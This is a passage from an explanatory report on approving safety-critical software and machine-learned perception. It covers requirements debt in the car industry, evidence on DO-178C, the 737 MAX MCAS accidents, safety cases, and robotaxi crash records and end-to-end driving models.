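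A list like this gives an assessor something definite to check, even if nobody can trace the weights. It cannot include undiscovered weaknesses, and people still have to decide how much evidence is enough for each item. The project was research into approval methods and did not put a driverless train into service.

### Why the trials were manageable

The aviation teams stayed at levels C and D and kept a pilot in charge. This was sensible for first attempts, but the trials therefore provide little evidence about levels A and B. The FAA could accept Collins's method for a system whose advice a pilot can ignore, without deciding what it would accept for one that lands an aircraft.

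The pilot is also a better backup for some of these functions than for others. A pilot who hears a sign read aloud incorrectly can look at the sign. But AOPA's example of PilotEye's value is a glider that the pilot has not seen and no other instrument shows. If PilotEye missed that glider, the pilot would be unlikely to correct the mistake. The flight would be no more dangerous than without PilotEye, unless the pilot relied on it and looked out of the window less.

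The research teams could also choose their own requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues could set the distance at 75 metres, and SMIRK's developers could leave out other traffic. An aircraft manufacturer has to accept the distance in which its aircraft can stop, and a carmaker has to accept the traffic on its customers' roads.

### What developers told interviewers

Another assumption in the trials was that requirements don't change while a team shows that it meets them. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied how requirements change in the car industry. "Requirements debt" means incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements that a team puts off fixing and that cause more work later.

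The paper reports 16 interviews of about an hour each, held between March and June 2025. Thirteen were with practitioners, mainly engineers and software architects, at companies including Volvo, Polestar, Scania and Zenseact, and three were with researchers. The paper says the practitioners came from 13 companies, but its table names only 11.

Several interviewees said their requirements were changing. An engineering manager said that crash-avoidance tests, once the same across Europe, were starting to differ from country to country. Another interviewee said the hardware was changing, with new cameras and laser scanners. Saeeda and Abraham point out that a new sensor can affect many requirements at once. If a manufacturer fits a camera with twice as many pixels in each direction, the pedestrian who was 47 pixels tall at 50 metres is now 94 pixels tall. The team then has to revise any requirement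 written in pixels and check whether its old test images are still useful.

A machine learning engineer said that the main requirement when a team retrains a model is that "even if there is a regression, it is justified by an improvement somewhere else". This may be realistic, but somebody has to decide whether detecting more cyclists at night justifies missing a few more children during the day.

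Other answers were vague. One researcher said that safety involves a vehicle that is "robust, work as intended, and be able to be resilient", which no tester could check. A solution architect was more specific, saying that engineers calculate accuracy for every scenario and use the worst result. By that rule, Herd and colleagues' detector would score 25% for finding people instead of 65%.

The evidence is weaker for debt than for change. Saeeda and Abraham report that interviewees described late validation, gaps in documents and broken traceability, but most of the remarks they quote are only about changes in technology or customers' expectations. For example, they link one interviewee's prediction that computers will move "into quantum in the future" to a backlog of verification work. The interview guide also included questions about evolving requirements from the start, so it is not surprising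 that the interviewees talked about them.

Saeeda and Abraham do not claim that their results are statistically representative. They chose interviewees, mostly from the Swedish car industry, for their experience, and did not count outdated requirements or measure the harm these caused. They also did not compare perception with ordinary car software, whose requirements also go out of date. The study is therefore good evidence that some experienced developers work with changing requirements, but it cannot show how common or dangerous the resulting debt is.

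The earlier interviews with six practitioners revealed data requirements that nobody had written, while Saeeda and Abraham focus mainly on requirements that people wrote but didn't update. A trace link helps little in either case, because an unwritten requirement leaves nothing to link to, and a link to an outdated one can make an old test look like current evidence.

Saeeda and Abraham suggest that companies keep a register of overdue checks. After a change of camera, for instance, the register would list every requirement and test that depended on the old camera until somebody had reviewed it. An assessor could then see which parts of the safety case were out of date, although the model itself would be no easier to understand.

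## Is tracing to requirements the right basis, or should standards judge results?

Keeping requirements up to date is worth the effort only if the method as a whole makes machines safer. Airliners provide the best evidence that it does, but it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from the standards.

### What the record of airliners shows

About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021, yet according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, investigators had never attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C that failed to implement its requirements. Software has also prevented many accidents. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, credits software-based warning systems with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground,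 which used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

This record is consistent with the standard working, but Rushby gives other possible reasons for it. Investigators study every accident and the industry learns from their reports. New airliners resemble old ones, most suppliers have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus have supervised them closely. Rushby warned that manufacturers were outsourcing more software to companies without this experience and supervising them less. If that makes software worse, the record could worsen even if the standard stays the same.

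There is no comparison group either, because regulators would not let airlines carry passengers in aircraft whose software was developed without a recognised process. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that careful developers may both follow a standard and build safe software, in which case the software is safe because of their care rather than the standard. At a workshop they organised in 2014, several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

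Rushby made a rough estimate of what the standard contributes. He calls a program perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Then

Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(imperfect) × Pr(failure if imperfect)

Some aircraft had serious incidents involving software long before that software had run for a billion hours, so Rushby put the failure rate of recent software at around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Heavy testing of whole aircraft might keep the failure probability of an imperfect program below 10⁻³. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a chance of about 10⁻⁴ that a level A program is imperfect. This would be a good result, but it is 100,000 times higher than the 10⁻⁹ that people might infer if they credited the standard with the whole record. Both inputs are guesses, and Rushby says he cut corners by mixing hourly rates with probabilities.

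### Do higher levels make software safer?

A committee of the US National Research Council looked for evidence about certification and found little. In its report, *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the committee wrote that the good record of aircraft software does not show that any particular process in DO-178B is necessary or worth its cost. It cited a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of aircraft software certified to level A or B. They found no discernible difference between the levels in the number of remaining defects, some of which were serious.

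The programming language seemed to matter much more. German and Mooney found one defect in every 6 to 60 lines of C, compared with one in 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed to make programs easier to check. They judged that about 1% of the defects had safety implications.

This is weaker evidence against the standard than it first appears. DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A and 65 for level B, so the two groups of developers had done nearly the same work. A comparison of levels A and D would be more informative.

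The main difference was that level A required MC/DC, the most demanding coverage measure. In a survey that the Council cites, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did, while 75% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Rushby suggests that MC/DC has a benefit such a survey would miss, which is that it forces people to write detailed requirements. Testers can achieve it with requirements-based tests only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code. But if writing such detailed requirements prevented many defects, German and Mooney should have found fewer of them at level A.

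John McDermid of the University of York has been asking for better evidence since at least 2001, when he questioned in *Software Safety* whether risk varies with the assurance level. The same year, McDermid and David Pumfrey asked why the standards differed so much. Such differences would be surprising if the standards committees had good evidence about which practices work.

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, accepts that nobody can measure the effect of a standard on accidents. He proposes testing whether each higher level of a standard removes more uncertainty about the software than the level below it. Experts could first examine this on paper, and researchers could then run trials with students or use companies' records. He expected the railway standard EN 50128 to fail this test.

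### Most dangerous errors begin in the requirements

Evidence about where errors come from is more consistent. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 87 safety-related errors in the Voyager spacecraft's software and 122 in Galileo's. Most came from requirements that did not match what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

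Lutz studied errors that engineers found during integration and system testing. Earlier tests would already have caught many ordinary coding mistakes, so the study probably overstates the share of errors due to requirements. But Rushby's review of airliner incidents supports a similar conclusion about software already in service.

DO-178C therefore seems to work well for its purpose, and the main weakness lies in the earlier step of setting the requirements. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, add that developers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements after deployment, so a team that has traced every requirement it knows about may still be missing some.

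### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

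In October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed 12 minutes after departure. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way the following March, six minutes into its flight. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports 189 deaths in the first crash and 157 in the second.

The reasoning behind MCAS can be laid out like that behind the Warsaw interlock:

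- **Software requirement:** if the measured angle is too high while a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up, move the stabiliser to lower the nose.
- **Sensor assumption:** the measured angle is the true angle.
- **Crew assumption:** if MCAS activates when it should not, the pilots will quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

Both assumptions were false in these accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crews, who faced several alarms at once, did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Boeing had also relied on that assumption when it classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

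In the mailing-list discussion *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels (2020) found no evidence that the MCAS software had failed to meet its requirements. The engineers seemed to have considered only a single activation, but MCAS could activate repeatedly until the stabiliser was fully nose-down. On this account, the aircraft could crash even if every line of code traced to a requirement and passed its tests.

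However, a heading in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. One of those requirements was that it must not interfere objectionably with the pilots' control of the aircraft. So the code was consistent with the detailed requirements, but those were not consistent with a broader requirement above them. A trace link could have connected the two levels of requirements, but a reviewer would still have had to realise what repeated activations would do to a crew.

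Boeing also failed to keep its documents up to date. It first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. According to MSDN Magazine, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the 0.6 degrees in the documents Boeing gave the FAA. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports that an international panel of regulators called the documentation fragmented and incomplete. A contributor to *Correctness by Construction* says Boeing changed the activation conditions without revisiting the hazard analysis.

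Good traceability should have led someone from the new figure back to the hazard analysis. The 737 MAX is therefore a reason to do tracing properly, but also a reason not to rely on it. A pedestrian detector has the same weakness. If engineers wrongly assume that a driver will take over within two seconds, a better detector will not correct the assumption.

### Three properties in place of a long list

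One response is to keep the aims of DO-178C but give developers more freedom in how to meet them. Michael Holloway of NASA began by writing out DO-178C's unstated argument, which assumes that others have already made the software's requirements safe. The standard's objectives then help to show that the software meets those requirements.

Knowing the reason for an objective makes it easier to judge a substitute. Rushby thinks MC/DC has three purposes: testing the code thoroughly, forcing developers to write detailed requirements, and exposing code that no test can reach. Counting how many nodes of a neural network the tests activate may partly serve the first purpose, but it does not force developers to write detailed requirements. However, a reconstruction like Holloway's is partly guesswork, because the committee did not record all its reasons, and writing an argument out does not guarantee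 that it is correct.

NASA, the FAA and companies then developed the Overarching Properties, which reduce the aims to three. The examples come from cases discussed earlier.

| Property | Meaning | How ordinary software can fail | Question for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written behaviour is what people actually need | The Warsaw interlock and MCAS | Is it safe to miss one frame in five? |
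| Correctness | The product behaves as written in all foreseeable conditions | A programmer types "and" instead of "or" | Does it find people when the sun is low? |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product beyond the written behaviour does no unacceptable harm | A maintenance switch raises the spoilers in flight | Does it depend on the colour of the road? |

This approach suits learned components in one respect, since developers would no longer need human-readable low-level requirements if they could show correctness another way, such as by testing on independent encounters. It also gives intent as much attention as correctness, which is sensible because most dangerous errors begin in the intent.

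Innocuity is much harder to show. In ordinary code, a reviewer can find the maintenance switch and ask what it is for. In a network, the same weights may help detect pedestrians and also make the detector depend on the road's colour, so nobody can remove or separately examine the unwanted part. Engineers can test for harmful behaviour, but only the kinds they have thought of.

The properties would also leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. Even though DO-178B had dozens of objectives, 76% of respondents in the survey cited by the National Research Council acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. Three broad properties could make that inconsistency worse unless regulators also agreed on what evidence is enough.

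### Safety cases and confirmation bias

A safety case gives developers similar freedom but makes them write the argument for their own product. Rushby explains that this could be better than a general standard because, when the argument behind a standard is unstated, nobody may notice that it doesn't fit a new product. The product can then pass because the only test is whether the evidence satisfies the standard. In 2007, the National Research Council similarly recommended explicit claims, evidence for them, and enough expertise to connect the two.

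UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was its main author. The standard requires a safety case, an independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal if a claim in the case were false, but it does not set a maximum miss rate or prescribe a type of sensor. It also contains long lists of hazards and mistakes that developers must consider. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the committee writing the aviation draft ED-324 drew on UL 4600.

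A team might claim that the detector at the crossing finds pedestrians in rain, and support the claim with 20,000 rainy pictures. The assessor could ask whether the pictures included people under umbrellas. If cars in service later lost track of people under umbrellas, the team would have to revise the argument.

Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. In the umbrella example, a team with that task would be more likely to look for ways to hide a pedestrian's head.

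The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review found the safety case worthless. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long service history must be safe, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

McDermid offers a partial remedy, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's way of setting out arguments. Each claim comes with possible rebuttals, which developers must answer. For example, one rebuttal to "testing shows that the software meets its requirements" is that the program might crash on some untested input. Developers could answer this by analysing the code with a suitable tool, but they would then have to address the possibility that the tool is wrong.

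This is more convincing if somebody outside the team writes the rebuttals. Even then, Leveson's objection has some merit, because an assessor usually starts from the developer's account of the system. But standards have the same problem when developers collect evidence just to tick off objectives. A safety case at least gives critics a written argument to challenge, which matters more for learned perception, where there is no long record showing that a standard set of activities is enough.

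### Judging by the crash record

Regulators could also accept a system because it performs well, regardless of what its developers documented. This would take the FAA's preference for judging the finished product much further. Robotaxis have now driven enough for regulators to try this approach with them.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its crash data with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance, and about 80% fewer with any injury. The cars rely heavily on learned perception, for which nobody has a complete specification, so these results are strong evidence that a vehicle can be safer than human drivers without one.

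The evidence is weaker for deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 1.5 deaths over the same distance with average human drivers. Even if the cars were no safer than human drivers, there would be about a 22% chance of no deaths. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human average.

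The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. No change to the Waymo's detector would have prevented the crash, but counting that death makes a large difference when only one or two are expected.

A percentage based on a few crashes is uncertain too. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes and the robotaxis had three. The reduction is 90%, but its 95% confidence interval is 71% to 98%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right.

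Evidence from past driving may not apply after a software update. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that a reliability claim applies only to the version that was tested, in the same conditions of use. Its example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, the program would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours before failing. Waymo's miles cover many versions of its software, and miles driven in Phoenix provide little evidence of how the software performs in snow.

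Restarting the mileage count after every update would be too strict, since most updates change only some of a car's behaviour. But a developer who wants to count miles driven before an update has to show that the update did not make anything worse. With a retrained network, that again requires testing in all the conditions that matter.

Cars can also have a low crash rate despite a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times, in some cases after an update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software that December. Nobody had been hurt, so the crash statistics did not reveal the problem. Testers can check whether a car meets a written requirement to stop for school buses, and one violation shows that something is wrong. Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued in 2024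 that a low overall crash rate does not excuse driving that would be negligent in a person.

Finally, someone has to allow the cars onto the road before they have a record to judge. Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, reported in September 2023 that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. The next month, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. It was designed to pull over after a minor collision, which was safe only if the software had located her correctly. A million miles was far too few to show how the cars would behave after such an unusual crash.

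### When there is no separate detector

All these approaches except crash statistics become harder to apply when one model does the whole driving task. Such an end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a planned path or control commands, and training adjusts all of it together so that the car drives well.

Without a separate detector, engineers have no component to assign the 50-metre requirement to. They can still require the car not to hit anyone, but they cannot divide that requirement between perception and planning.

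| Basis for acceptance | What still works | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Linking requirements on the whole car to tests of the whole car | Breaking requirements into smaller ones and finding which part failed |
| Overarching Properties | Judging intent, and testing correctness on the road | Showing innocuity, because unwanted behaviour could affect any part of driving |
| Safety case | Arguing from tests, monitors and limits on where the car drives | Supporting the argument with evidence about separate parts |
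| Crash record | Counting crashes per mile | Deciding whether old miles still count after retraining |

End-to-end models are also harder to test. Engineers can run a detector on thousands of recorded images and count the objects it misses. But if an end-to-end model steers left where the recorded car went straight, the next recorded image no longer shows what the camera would see after that turn. Engineers therefore need a simulator that generates new images in response to the model's steering, and they have to show that the model reacts to those images as it would to real ones.

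Developers disagree about how serious this is. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended end-to-end driving, arguing that people cannot write good rules for many everyday choices, such as whether to briefly enter the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. He also argued that it is hard to define what perception software should pass to planning software. A detector that reports only "pedestrian, 50 metres" discards information about whether the pedestrian is about to cross.

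Elluswamy added that an end-to-end model need not be a black box, because developers can train it to produce outputs that people can read, such as a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. These outputs help developers find faults, but the map may show a pedestrian to whom the driving part of the model does not respond. A requirement on the map therefore does not necessarily constrain the driving.

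Amnon Shashua, chief executive of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took the opposite view in 2025. He doubted that a single end-to-end network would be reliable enough to drive without supervision, and favoured several subsystems that work in different ways. An end-to-end model also extends the problem of tracing design to requirements from perception to the whole driving task.

Other developers have kept some structure in their driving systems. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its driving model end to end, but that the model also produces explicit information about objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional driving system, with a safety evaluator that selects which one drives.

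Both designs resemble the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler component can overrule a complex one. They also let engineers assign the 50-metre requirement to a specific component, because software that checks whether a path is clear must locate pedestrians. Engineers can test that software separately and trace its requirements. But it probably uses a learned detector too, and if that detector misses the same pedestrian as the end-to-end model, the software will approve a path that hits her.
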